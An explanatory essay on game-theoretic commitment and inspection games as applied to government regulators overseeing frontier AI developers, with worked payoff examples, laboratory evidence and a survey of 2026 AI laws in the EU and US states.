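# Regulator commitment and information problems in overseeing frontier AI developers

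## What it means for a regulator to act first

A government announces a rule and later enforces it or fails to. In between, the company decides how to behave, based largely on what it expects the government to do. Economists and game theorists have studied this gap between announcement and action since the 1950s, in wage bargaining, military deterrence, monetary policy and bank supervision. It now matters for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The public bodies that oversee them are mostly new and know less about the models than the companies do.

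Suppose a regulator announces that it will inspect a developer's safety tests before every model release. ("Inspection" here also covers audits, model evaluations and demands for documents.) The developer then decides how much testing to do. Thorough testing takes staff time and delays the release. When the release date comes, the regulator has to decide whether to carry out the inspection. If the developer has tested thoroughly, the inspection costs money and finds nothing. If it has tested thinly, the inspection may find a problem, but then the regulator must hold up a product that customers want and defend its decision in court and in the press. The regulator may well prefer to skip the inspection, and a developer that expects this will test less from the start.

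### Leaders and followers

In game theory, the leader is the party that fixes its strategy first. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) describe the Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, as one in which the leader publicly commits to a strategy and the follower plays a best response to it. The leader therefore chooses its strategy with the follower's response in mind.

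A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each chosen without knowledge of the other, from which neither party gains by deviating alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, calls it a complete prediction of a game. Because neither party gains by deviating, the prediction does not defeat itself. A prediction that the regulator always inspects and the developer always tests thoroughly would fail, because the regulator could save money by not inspecting such a developer, and the developer would then do better to test less thoroughly.

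A regulator can escape this circle by acting first, as the leader. If it has fixed a policy of inspecting and can no longer drop it, it can't save resources by skipping inspections, and a developer that knows this will test. The handbook chapter *Inspection games* describes an inspector who becomes the leader by announcing his strategy and committing himself to it, both of which are necessary.

The leader is the party that first commits to a choice, even if the other party speaks first. In the example, the regulator spoke first but remained free to skip the inspection. The developer committed first, by fixing the amount of testing, so it was the leader and the regulator had to respond to its choice.

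### Binding oneself

Commitment means binding oneself to a course of action so that one carries it out even when it later becomes unattractive. The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

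His illustration is a man who wants to buy a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to him. He would like to pay $16,000, but saying that he will go no higher achieves nothing, since the seller knows that he would. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $19,000 would then cost him $24,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he will go no higher is now true, and he need only show the seller the bet to prove it.

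Threats work in the same way. Sometimes the threatener is only telling the other side what he would do anyway. In other cases he threatens an act that would hurt him too, which Schelling pointed out he has no wish to carry out, before the event or after it. He still has a reason to bind himself to do it, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. A threat is credible if the other side has reason to believe it will be carried out. Schelling remarked that a threat can be so large that it is hard to believe, such as long imprisonment for overtime parking. A regulator whose only sanction is to take a popular product off the market has a version of this problem.

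Several of the arrangements he listed apply directly to regulators. Police officers carry numbered tickets that they cannot erase, so an officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer give in to the driver's threats. A government negotiator whose legislature has fixed his position by law can hold it more firmly than one who is free to make the best deal available. An insurance company's threat to sue is more believable than a private motorist's because the company has a reputation to keep up for the next accident. But a regulator stakes its reputation only if people outside the negotiation learn what it first demanded and what it finally accepted.

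Schelling also described ways to defeat a commitment. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. An opponent can argue that the commitment, properly read, does not cover the case, which is easy when the wording is vague. A promise to act against "inadequate" testing is far more open to this argument than a promise to act when a developer has not filed a given test result. The party under threat can also act before the threat is made, as a developer does when it releases a model before the rule is ready.

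### Why good intentions are not enough

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a regulator can have trouble keeping its word even when it is capable, independent of industry and acting in the public interest. The problem, called time inconsistency, is that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to follow once others have acted on the announcement.

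Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds there. The government says it will not build dams or levees, and if people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But everyone can foresee that once the houses are built, protecting them will be better than letting them flood. So people build, and the army's engineers then put up levees. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), on awarding the two economists the Nobel prize, that this can happen even when the government and citizens share the same aims and there is no unforeseen shock.

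The mathematics comes down to one missing term. Write x₁ for what people do in the first period, x₂ for what they do in the second, π₂ for the policy of the second period and S for the welfare of society. People choose x₁ with an eye to the π₂ they expect. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ counts its direct effect on S and its effect through x₂. A government that chose π₂ in advance, and could not change it, would also count

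(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first factor is how much the expected policy changes early behaviour, and the second is what that change is worth to society. By the second period x₁ has already been chosen, so the government ignores the whole term. In the AI example, x₁ is the developer's testing and π₂ is the inspection. On release day the regulator weighs the cost of inspecting against any harm the inspection might still prevent. It does not count the testing the developer would have done if it had firmly expected an inspection, because it is too late to bring that testing about.

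The term in this expression is zero, so commitment has no value, if the developer's testing does not respond to the inspections it expects or if more testing would not benefit society. Otherwise, a regulator that decides case by case loses the benefit of commitment, even if each decision looks sensible.

A regulator that keeps its discretion gains flexibility. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, give the example of a river that almost never floods. If it did flood, a rule against ever giving relief would deny help to people who took no foolish risk. They also point out that a rule can respond to circumstances if the response is fixed beforehand, for instance by capping flood relief at 10 percent of a property's value. A regulator could likewise commit to inspecting only models that exceed a stated level of capability. Such a rule would not help with dangers that nobody thought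 of when writing it, and AI may pose many of these.

### Three conditions for leading

A regulator can act first only if it can bind itself to a policy, the developer sees and believes that policy, and the regulator can detect violations. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Schelling studied the ability to bind oneself, and the devices for doing so are described below. The developer must also be able to see the regulator's policy. Publication in an official journal makes the written policy visible, but the developer needs to see how the regulator actually enforces it, which is much harder to observe. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's view of the leader's move eliminates the advantage of moving first. Suppose the developer is certain that the regulator will rarely inspect. If it hears that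 inspections have increased, it assumes the report is wrong and tests no more than before. The regulator knows that more inspections won't change the developer's behavior, so it has no reason to carry them out.

Bagwell's result should probably worry a regulator less than it first appears to. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that it depends on restricting the parties to pure strategies, in which each settles on one action for certain. If the leader may randomise, the follower cannot be sure what the leader has done and so has a reason to attend to the signal. When the noise is small, there is then an equilibrium close to the original Stackelberg outcome. In the experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, people played four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a signal of different quality, and the results for experienced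 players did not support his prediction.

In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Vardy (2013) model a follower that can see the leader's action clearly, but only at a small cost. In many standard games, the payoffs are then the same as if the follower could not see the action at all. A regulator can reduce this cost by publishing its inspection plans and their results, so that developers don't have to search for them.

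Deterrence also depends on how well the regulator can observe the developer's conduct. The detection rate is the probability that an inspection finds an existing violation. A regulator that finds few violations will deter little, even if it has bound itself to punish every violation it finds and every developer believes it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers told EU leaders that the most demanding duties on AI companies rest on the companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, evaluation results and the computing power that companies use. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the EU's powers over these companies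 took effect in August 2026.

### The parties in December 2026, and what their laws commit them to

Only a few companies develop frontier AI. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also train highly capable models. No single authority oversees them all.

The European Commission and its AI Office enforce the EU AI Act. The United States has no federal statute for frontier models. Tam's *United States* describes the federal approach as mostly voluntary, while bills on independent audits, incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms have yet to become law. The federal body that evaluates models, originally the US AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress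 will ask whether recent staffing changes have weakened it.

At the state level, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to report critical incidents and publish a safety framework, a document describing which risks the company tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and on 17 November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

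Several governments have legislated, some of them before the worst incidents, but passing a law first does not commit a regulator to enforcing it. A statute usually gives a regulator powers and lets it decide how to use them, which leaves it in the same position as on release day in the example. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists choices that California faces as it implements SB 53: which companies the policies should cover, how detailed the frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. A developer could not tell from the statute alone how strict the state will be.

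Legislatures can change their minds as well. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. In July an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to December 2027 and the duties for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts to August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the stated reasons were the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Even a reasonable postponement like this one shows companies that the next date may move too. The amending law did not change the duties on frontier developers, so it is weak evidence about how the AI Office will treat them.

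### Devices that can bind a regulator

Governments have a number of ways to make their own retreat harder.

- A statutory duty with a deadline turns inaction into a breach of law, which a court can order the regulator to put right.
- Delegation to an independent agency hands the decision to officials who do not answer day by day to the politicians who would feel the pressure to relent.
- A protected budget stops a government or legislature from quietly ending enforcement by starving it of money.
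- An automatic penalty follows from a stated fact with no fresh decision by anyone, much as the trigger that Buol and Vaughan describe forces bank supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below a set ratio.
- Licensing makes refusal the default, so that a regulator that does nothing has blocked the release instead of permitting it.
- A right of private suit lets injured people bring a case that the regulator would rather leave alone.

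Licensing is the biggest change because it moves the burden of proof to the company. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a theoretical study of rules that require AI providers to show that they comply, warns that this shift may make it more expensive to enter the market and entrench the companies that can best afford it.

None of the devices is permanent, because, as Schelling said of the bet, somebody can always release the party that made it. How well a device holds depends on who can grant that release and how easily the developer can get to them. If an agency head can waive a penalty, the developer has only one person to persuade and can reach them by phone. Repealing a right to sue takes a majority in a legislature, which is slower and more public, though large companies have won such repeals before.

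## The inspection game worked with numbers

In an inspection game, one player decides whether to inspect and the other decides whether to comply. The regulator and the developer in the release-day example are playing such a game. Working through it with numbers shows how much the regulator gains from being able to commit, and how much of that gain remains when inspections miss violations or when the developer can't see how often the regulator inspects.

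The payoffs below are illustrative and cover one model release. Complying means testing as thoroughly as the rule requires.

| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Regulator −1, developer 0 | Regulator −4, developer −8 |
| Regulator does not inspect | Regulator 0, developer 0 | Regulator −10, developer +2 |

The regulator loses 1 by inspecting. It loses 10 from an undetected violation, because a badly tested model reaches the public. If an inspection finds the violation, the regulator loses 4 in all, which is still much worse than compliance. Von Stengel (2016) points out in *Recursive Inspection Games* that even a caught violation means the inspection regime has failed. The developer gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 8 from one that an inspection finds.

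### Without commitment

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the regulator is sure the developer will comply, it saves 1 by not inspecting. The developer then gains 2 by violating, and the regulator in turn cuts its loss from 10 to 4 by inspecting again. In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

Let p be the probability of an inspection. A developer that violates expects

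2(1 − p) − 8p = 2 − 10p

and a developer that complies gets 0. The two are equal when p = 0.2.

Let q be the probability of a violation. The regulator expects −1(1 − q) − 4q = −1 − 3q if it inspects and −10q if it does not. These are equal when 7q = 1, so the developer violates with probability 1/7, or about 14 percent of the time. The regulator's expected payoff is −10/7, or about −1.43, and the developer's is 0.

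The regulator's inspection rate depends only on the developer's gains and losses, and the developer's violation rate depends only on the regulator's costs.

### With the regulator as leader

Suppose the regulator can commit to a value of p, and the developer sees it before deciding how much to test. If p is below 0.2, the developer violates and the regulator gets −10 + 6p, which is less than −8.8. If p is above 0.2, the developer complies and the regulator pays only for its inspections, so its payoff is −p. The regulator's best choice is 0.2, the lowest rate that deters violation, which gives it −0.2.

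The regulator's expected loss falls from 1.43 to 0.2, although the regulator inspects exactly as often as before. The whole gain comes from the developer complying every time instead of six times in seven. The developer is no worse off, since its expected payoff is 0 in both cases.

At an inspection probability of exactly 0.2, the developer is indifferent between complying and violating. Michael Maschler, who introduced inspector leadership in 1966, assumed that an indifferent inspectee would do what suits the inspector. He added that an inspector who doubts this can announce a slightly higher probability and lose almost nothing, as von Stengel recounts. At 0.21, violating is worth −0.1 to the developer, and the regulator's payoff is −0.21.

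A real regulator would want a wider margin, because it does not know exactly what a violation is worth to the developer. If the gain is 3 and not 2, the threshold rises to 3/11, or about 0.27. An announced rate of 0.21 then leads to a violation at every release and gives the regulator a payoff of −8.74. A rate of 0.3 would deter the developer in either case, and would lower the regulator's payoff by only 0.09 if the gain were 2. An unsure regulator should therefore err on the high side, because inspecting slightly too little reduces its payoff far more than inspecting slightly too much.

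The leader's outcome has a serious credibility problem, the same time inconsistency as in the flood plain example. Once the developer has complied, inspecting gives the regulator −1 and not inspecting gives it 0, so a regulator that is free to choose will not inspect. A developer that foresees this has no reason to believe the announced inspection probability of 0.2, and the two return to the equilibrium in which the developer violates one time in seven.

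A visible cap on the number of inspections also weakens deterrence. Von Stengel analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover and faces an inspectee who can count the visits. If the inspector can commit, the inspectee complies while any inspections remain and violates once they run out. With a spring release and an autumn release, the payoffs above and only one inspection available, his formula gives a probability of 1/6 for inspecting in spring; otherwise the regulator keeps the inspection for autumn. The developer complies in spring, but one time in six the inspection has been used by autumn, and the developer violates knowing it won't be inspected. A regulator that can make two inspections, and inspects each release independently with probability 0.2, deters both violations and carries out only 0.4 inspections on average. It needs the second inspection available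 mostly so that the developer never sees the inspections run out.

### Raising the penalty

Legislators often respond to poor compliance with bigger fines. Suppose the developer's loss if caught rises from 8 to 18. Violating is now worth 2 − 20p, so the developer is indifferent at an inspection rate of 0.1.

Without commitment, inspections fall by half, but the developer still violates one time in seven. The equation that fixes q contains only the regulator's payoffs, so q doesn't change, and the regulator's expected payoff stays at −1.43. The share of releases with an uncaught violation rises slightly, from 11.4 to 12.9 percent.

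The political scientist George Tsebelis published this result in 1989 in response to Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime. In Becker's model, the chance of getting caught is a fixed number, so a harsher penalty reduces crime. Tsebelis objected that police officers and prosecutors choose that number, and that they will enforce the law less strictly if they expect harsher penalties to deter crime.

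A regulator that can commit does benefit from the larger fine. The inspection rate it needs to announce falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the developer still complies every time, and the regulator's payoff improves from −0.2 to −0.1.

A government that can't make its regulator commit would do better to change the regulator's incentives. If each inspection cost 0.5 instead of 1, the equilibrium violation rate would halve to 1/14. Easier access to a developer's test records, for example, would reduce violations, but a larger fine would not.

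### Laboratory tests

Heiko Rauhut tested Tsebelis's prediction on 196 people at the University of Leipzig and reported the results in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009). *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) describes the design more fully. The participants first earned money in a quiz. The computer then made half of them inspectors and half inspectees, who could steal from one another. Participants kept these roles for 30 rounds, and the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors each round. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to check on one inspectee and earned 10 for finding a theft.

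The penalty for a thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the low penalty and others with the high one. In the Nash equilibrium, inspectors check 83 percent of the time under the low penalty and 20 percent under the high one, and the theft rate is 50 percent under both.

The results lay between Becker's prediction and Tsebelis's. In the sessions that began with the low penalty, the middle half of the rounds had theft rates of 54 to 66 percent under the low penalty and 33 to 46 percent under the high one. Inspection rates fell from 48 to 56 percent to 31 to 40 percent. The pattern was the same but weaker in the sessions that began with the high penalty. Rauhut's 2006 slides, *Crime and Punishment*, report that the high penalty reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15. In equilibrium, theft would not have changed and inspection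 would have fallen by 63 points.

So inspectors checked less often when penalties rose, as Tsebelis expected, but the drop was far too small to cancel the deterrent. To explain this, Rauhut and Junker simulated players whose decisions were partly random. The simulation matched the data best when about half of each decision was random. Without any randomness, the penalty had no effect on theft. They concluded that punishment works because people are not fully rational.

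Tsebelis's logic also implies that paying inspectors more for each crime they find should reduce crime without increasing inspections. Rauhut (2015) tested this prediction in an experiment with 200 people, reported in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* Crime fell, but inspections also rose. In both experiments, people responded to the other side's incentives and to their own.

A frontier developer has lawyers and policy staff, so it may predict a regulator's behaviour better than a student predicts a stranger's. If so, Tsebelis's effect could be stronger for AI companies than in Leipzig, though nobody has measured this. None of the inspectors in these experiments could commit to an inspection rate in advance, so the results apply only to cases without commitment.

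### When inspections miss violations

So far every inspection of a violator has found the violation. Return to the loss of 8 and let d be the detection rate. A violating developer now gets caught with probability p × d and expects 2 − 10pd. To deter it, the regulator needs

p × d ≥ 0.2

If an inspection has a 50 percent chance of finding a violation, the regulator has to inspect 40 percent of releases to deter the developer. If the chance is 25 percent, the regulator has to inspect 80 percent. If it is 20 percent (d = 0.2), the regulator has to inspect every release, and below that no inspection rate is enough.

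The next table compares the regulator's position with and without commitment. It assumes that when an inspection misses a violation, the regulator bears both the full harm of 10 and the cost of the inspection. The violation rate without commitment is then 1/(7d).

| Detection rate | Inspection rate needed to deter | Regulator's payoff with commitment | Violation rate without commitment | Regulator's payoff without commitment |
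|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.20 | 14% | −1.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.40 | 29% | −2.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | −0.80 | 57% | −5.71 |
| 0.1 | None is enough | −10 | 100% | −10 |

Commitment is worth more in absolute terms as detection gets worse, until detection falls below the threshold and commitment is worth nothing.

A larger penalty lowers the threshold for deterrence. If g is the developer's gain from an undetected violation and L its loss if caught, deterrence requires p × d to be at least g/(g + L). With a loss of 18, the threshold is 0.1, so a regulator with a detection rate of 0.1 could deter the developer only by inspecting everything. A regulator that can't improve its tests may therefore need penalties so severe that developers doubt it would impose them.

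False alarms also raise the required inspection rate. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* (1996), from a textbook on verifying data, notes that both sides want to avoid them. Suppose an inspection finds half of all violations but also wrongly accuses one compliant developer in ten, which then loses 8. At inspection rate p, compliance is now worth −0.8p instead of 0, so the rate needed to deter violations rises from 0.40 to about 0.48.

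The detection rate d also depends partly on the developer. In *Inspection games*, the handbook survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, an inspectee can manipulate the data the inspector relies on to conceal illegal actions. If a developer can push d from 0.5 to 0.15 by choosing what the inspectors see, a policy of inspecting 40 percent of releases stops working, even if the regulator follows it exactly.

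### How general the advantage is

The regulator's gain from leading is one case of a theorem. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) showed that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the same game without commitment. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, such as inspecting 20 percent of the time. If the payoffs have no ties, the leader has a single equilibrium payoff, which is at least as high as its payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment. If there are ties, the leader may have a range of equilibrium payoffs, and the lowest and highest are at least as high as its lowest and highest Nash payoffs, respectively. An early version of the paper circulated in 2004 as *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*.

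*Stackelberg equilibrium and Security Games* (Kroer, 2022) gives a short proof that being able to commit never leaves the leader worse off than in its best Nash equilibrium, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader can commit to its own strategy from that equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is then still a best response, so the follower will choose a different one only if it is equally good for the follower and at least as good for the leader. This commitment therefore secures the leader at least its Nash payoff, and a different commitment may give it more.

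The theorem holds under several conditions:

- The leader must be free to randomise. A player who has to commit to a single move in rock-paper-scissors loses every time. In the inspection game, a promise to inspect every release gives the regulator −1, which beats −1.43 but falls well short of −0.2.
- There must be only two players. With three or more, von Stengel and Zamir found, the result no longer holds in general. A regulator facing several developers that also watch one another has no such guarantee, though it may still gain.
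- The follower must see the commitment, believe that it is irrevocable and respond in its own best interest.

The leader also has to know the follower's payoffs to choose the right commitment. Kroer lists perfect observation, known payoffs and perfect rationality as the assumptions easiest to criticize when the model is applied to security.

In a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is always the other's gain, the leader gets only its Nash equilibrium payoff. The regulator gains from leading because its interests partly coincide with the developer's. Both would rather avoid a caught violation, which means a loss of 4 for the regulator and 8 for the developer. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, in a game without ties, a leader does strictly better than in an equilibrium where both sides fully randomise, unless its equilibrium strategy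 also maximises its worst-case payoff. Here the regulator maximises its worst-case payoff, at −4, by always inspecting. Its equilibrium inspection rate is only 0.2, so it strictly gains by leading.

### Noise in what the follower sees

The game that Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller used in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* shows how the slight noise Bagwell described can remove the leader's advantage. The leader chooses S or C, and the follower sees a signal of that choice before choosing S or C. The follower always earns more by matching the leader. The leader gets 4.80 if both choose S and 3.20 if both choose C, so with a perfect signal it picks S and the follower does the same.

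But the leader would get 6.40 if it chose C while the follower chose S. Suppose the signal is wrong 1 percent of the time and the follower is certain that the leader has chosen S. If the signal shows C, the follower treats it as an error and still plays S. The leader can then switch to C and get 6.40, so the follower can't be certain that the leader will choose S. In the only equilibrium where both sides choose definite moves, both play C, as they would if the follower had seen no signal.

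The randomising leader that van Damme and Hurkens proposed avoids this. Suppose the signal is wrong 10 percent of the time and the leader plays S with probability 0.9. When the signal shows C, it is equally likely that the leader chose C and that the signal is wrong, so the follower is indifferent between S and C. In equilibrium, the follower responds to that signal with C 62.5 percent of the time, which means the leader gains nothing by switching to C, and play stays close to the Stackelberg outcome.

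Huck and Müller compared the two predictions at Humboldt University in Berlin in 1998. In the working-paper version of the experiment, 120 economics students played five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice, with signals that were wrong 0, 1 or 10 percent of the time. Each noise level had 20 leaders. With 1 percent noise, 13 of them chose S in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10 percent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. With no noise, it went from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller attributed largely to boredom. Heavy noise pushed people towards Bagwell's outcome at first, but they moved away from it with experience.

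Later theoretical results are mixed, but they mostly support the leader's advantage. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that, except for special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives a little noise. But Huck and Müller cite work by Adolph (1996) in which players also sometimes make mistakes in carrying out their choices. The leader's advantage then disappears if the noise in the signal is small relative to those mistakes.

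Morgan and Vardy showed that a small cost of looking can have the same effect as noise, but they also found that the value of commitment returns when players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, models a contest in which the follower chooses how precise a signal to pay for, and finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. However, Bagwell and his critics were arguing about slight noise, and the noise around an inspection rate can be very large.

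### Seeing a probability

A developer knows whether inspectors came, but it can estimate the probability of inspection only over many releases. If the regulator announces a rate of 0.2 and no inspector appears for five releases in a row, the developer learns little, because this happens about a third of the time at a true rate of 0.2. The probability of such a run falls below 5 percent only after 14 releases. A company with six major releases a year would therefore need more than two years to detect that a regulator never inspects. To distinguish a rate of 0.2 from a rate of 0.1 with reasonable confidence, it would need roughly 80 releases.

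Penalties are much easier to see than the chance of detection, and people do not seem to infer one from the other. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, ran an online experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. This person knew the penalty but not the probability of detection, which another member had chosen from five levels between 25 and 85 percent. When a participant had deliberately set the penalty, higher penalties went with higher detection, the opposite of what Tsebelis's argument suggests. But the potential takers' beliefs about detection hardly moved on average, because about a third expected more detection when the penalty was higher and another third expected less. If a regulator increases both inspections and fines, the companies it oversees may therefore notice only the higher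 fines.

The number of violations a regulator catches does not reveal its inspection rate either. With perfect detection, it finds violations in 4 percent of releases whether it inspects 40 percent of them and 10 percent of developers violate the rules, or it inspects 10 percent and 40 percent violate them. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority, such as a legislature, that sees only how many offenders its monitoring agent has caught. When several levels of monitoring would produce the same count, the authority can get the agent to carry out only the lowest of them. Raising the expected punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum monitoring the authority can obtain.

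One solution is to make the randomising device visible. Von Stengel describes an inspector who commits by using a "roulette wheel" whose probabilities others can verify. A regulator could hold a public draw for each release, with a one-in-five chance of inspection, after the developer has settled its testing. The developer could then check the draw instead of estimating the rate from past inspections. If the draw called for an inspection and none took place, the developer would know at once that the regulator had broken its commitment.

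Repetition helps in two ways. First, developers can pool their experience. If five companies each make six releases a year and the regulator publishes every inspection, the 14 releases needed to expose complete inaction take under six months. Second, skipping an inspection can hurt the regulator later. Suppose developers stop believing the regulator once they see it skip an inspection it owed, and the game reverts to the Nash equilibrium for good. Skipping raises the regulator's payoff by 1 today but lowers it by 1.23 at every later release, from −0.2 to −1.43. If developers always notice, the regulator will keep its word as long as it values each release at least 45 percent as much as the one before. If they notice only one skipped inspection in ten, the threshold rises to 89 percent, and an official who expects to leave the agency within a year may not value later releases that highly.

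## When leading beats following, and the models built for AI firms

The theorem that a leader never loses by committing compares leading with choosing at the same time as the other side. A regulator can often wait instead, see what a company has done, and then decide how hard to respond. Waiting is sometimes better than leading, depending largely on the size of the penalty and how much of the harm the regulator can still undo.

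Leshem and Tabbach (2012) compared the two options in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*. One of their examples is the criminal investigation division of the US Environmental Protection Agency. It could commit to investigating every oil spill with the same intensity, or it could look at each spill first and put more effort into the large ones. The uniform policy deters polluters but spends too much on small spills. The flexible policy matches spending to the damage, but it deters polluters only because they expect a bigger spill to bring a tougher investigation.

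Earlier work on inspection games largely dismissed the idea of an offender as leader, since nobody can credibly commit to breaking the law. Leshem and Tabbach reply that an offender who dumps waste doesn't need to promise anything, because he can't undo the dumping. Their argument requires a violation that the regulator can see. With a spill, the regulator knows the size and only has to find the culprit and collect evidence. When a developer tests a model too thinly, outsiders usually see nothing, so the regulator can't follow in this sense until something goes wrong in public or somebody reports it.

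### Payoffs and reaction curves

In the earlier inspection game, the developer either complied or violated. Here the offender chooses how far to violate, from q = 0 (full compliance) to q = 1. The regulator chooses p, which now stands for the probability of catching him. The offender's payoff is

v = (1 − p)G(q) − pqS

G(q) is his gain from a violation of size q, which he keeps only if he escapes, and S is the penalty for a full violation. The regulator's payoff is

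u = −[c(p) + (1 − rp)qH]

Here c(p) is the cost of enforcement, H is the harm from a full violation, and r is the share of that harm undone by catching the offender, for instance by making a polluter pay for the clean-up. Leshem and Tabbach assume that the offender's gain rises ever more slowly with q and that enforcement costs rise ever faster with p.

Each side's reaction curve gives its best reply to the other's choice. The offender raises q until a little more violation gains him nothing:

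(1 − p)G′(q) = pS

He therefore violates less as p rises, and he complies fully once p reaches G′(0)/(G′(0) + S). The regulator raises p until a little more enforcement costs as much as the harm it undoes:

c′(p) = rqH

A regulator that acts after the violation works harder against larger violations and ignores any smaller than c′(0)/(rH). The penalty S does not enter its decision, because by then it can only undo harm and is too late to deter the violation. In Kydland and Prescott's account of time inconsistency, the policymaker likewise ignores how its policy affects earlier choices.

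Compared with the Nash equilibrium, a regulator that leads chooses a higher p to push q down, and an offender who leads chooses a lower q to keep p down. Leshem and Tabbach liken the case where the offender leads to the tacit truce that people often suspect between police and organised crime, in which a gang limits its activity and the police go easy on it. The regulator benefits from the offender's restraint, so it does better than when both sides move at once, whether it leads or follows.

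### The worked example

Leshem and Tabbach take G(q) = 2q − q² and c(p) = (0.1 + p)³, with harm H = 1, penalty S = 0.8 and r = 1, so that catching the offender undoes all the harm. The reaction curves are then

q = 1 − 0.4p/(1 − p)

p = √(q/3) − 0.1

With simultaneous moves, the outcome is where the curves cross, at a violation of about 0.74 and a detection probability of about 0.40.

A regulator that leads puts the offender's curve into its own cost, which becomes

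(0.1 + p)³ + 1 − 1.4p

This is lowest where 3(0.1 + p)² = 1.4, at p ≈ 0.58, and the offender replies with q ≈ 0.44. If the offender leads, he substitutes the regulator's curve into his own payoff, which is highest at q ≈ 0.49, and the regulator replies with p ≈ 0.30.

| | Violation | Detection probability | Enforcement spending | Harm left | Regulator's total cost | Offender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
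| Simultaneous moves | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Regulator leads | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Offender leads | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The regulator does best by waiting. Leading cuts the remaining harm by almost half compared with following, but enforcement costs nearly five times as much. Violations are only slightly lower when the regulator leads, because an offender who moves first already holds back if he expects a tougher response to a larger violation. The offender also prefers to go first.

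### Why this does not contradict the theorem

The theorem implies that the regulator's cost when it leads (0.50) can't be higher than its cost with simultaneous moves (0.57), but it doesn't establish whether leading is better than following.

Following is better for the regulator here because Leshem and Tabbach let it commit only to a single p, whatever the offender does. If it could commit to a schedule with a different p for each size of violation, it could promise the same responses it would have made as a follower, and leading would then cost at most 0.41. It could even promise to detect any violation with certainty and to do no enforcement otherwise. The offender would then comply, and the regulator would spend almost nothing.

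Leshem and Tabbach set this possibility aside as costly to establish and unlikely to be credible. In their example, detecting a violation with certainty costs 1.33, which is more than the harm from even the worst violation, so a threat to do it is hard to believe. A milder schedule also deters, as long as p is at least (2 − q)/(2.8 − q) for a violation of size q. For a full violation, that requires a p of 0.56. The regulator would choose 0.48 anyway, so carrying out the threat raises its cost by only 0.01. For a violation of 0.1, the schedule requires a p of 0.70, while the regulator would choose 0.08, and carrying out the threat raises its cost by 0.45. The milder threat is therefore fairly believable for serious violations but not for minor ones.

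### Larger penalties favour leading

Leshem and Tabbach show that a regulator gains nothing by leading if it cannot impose a penalty. An offender who can lose only his gains violates fully if the regulator first commits to any detection probability below 1. He violates less when he moves first, because the regulator is less likely to catch a smaller violation. A regulator without penalties should therefore wait for the offender to move.

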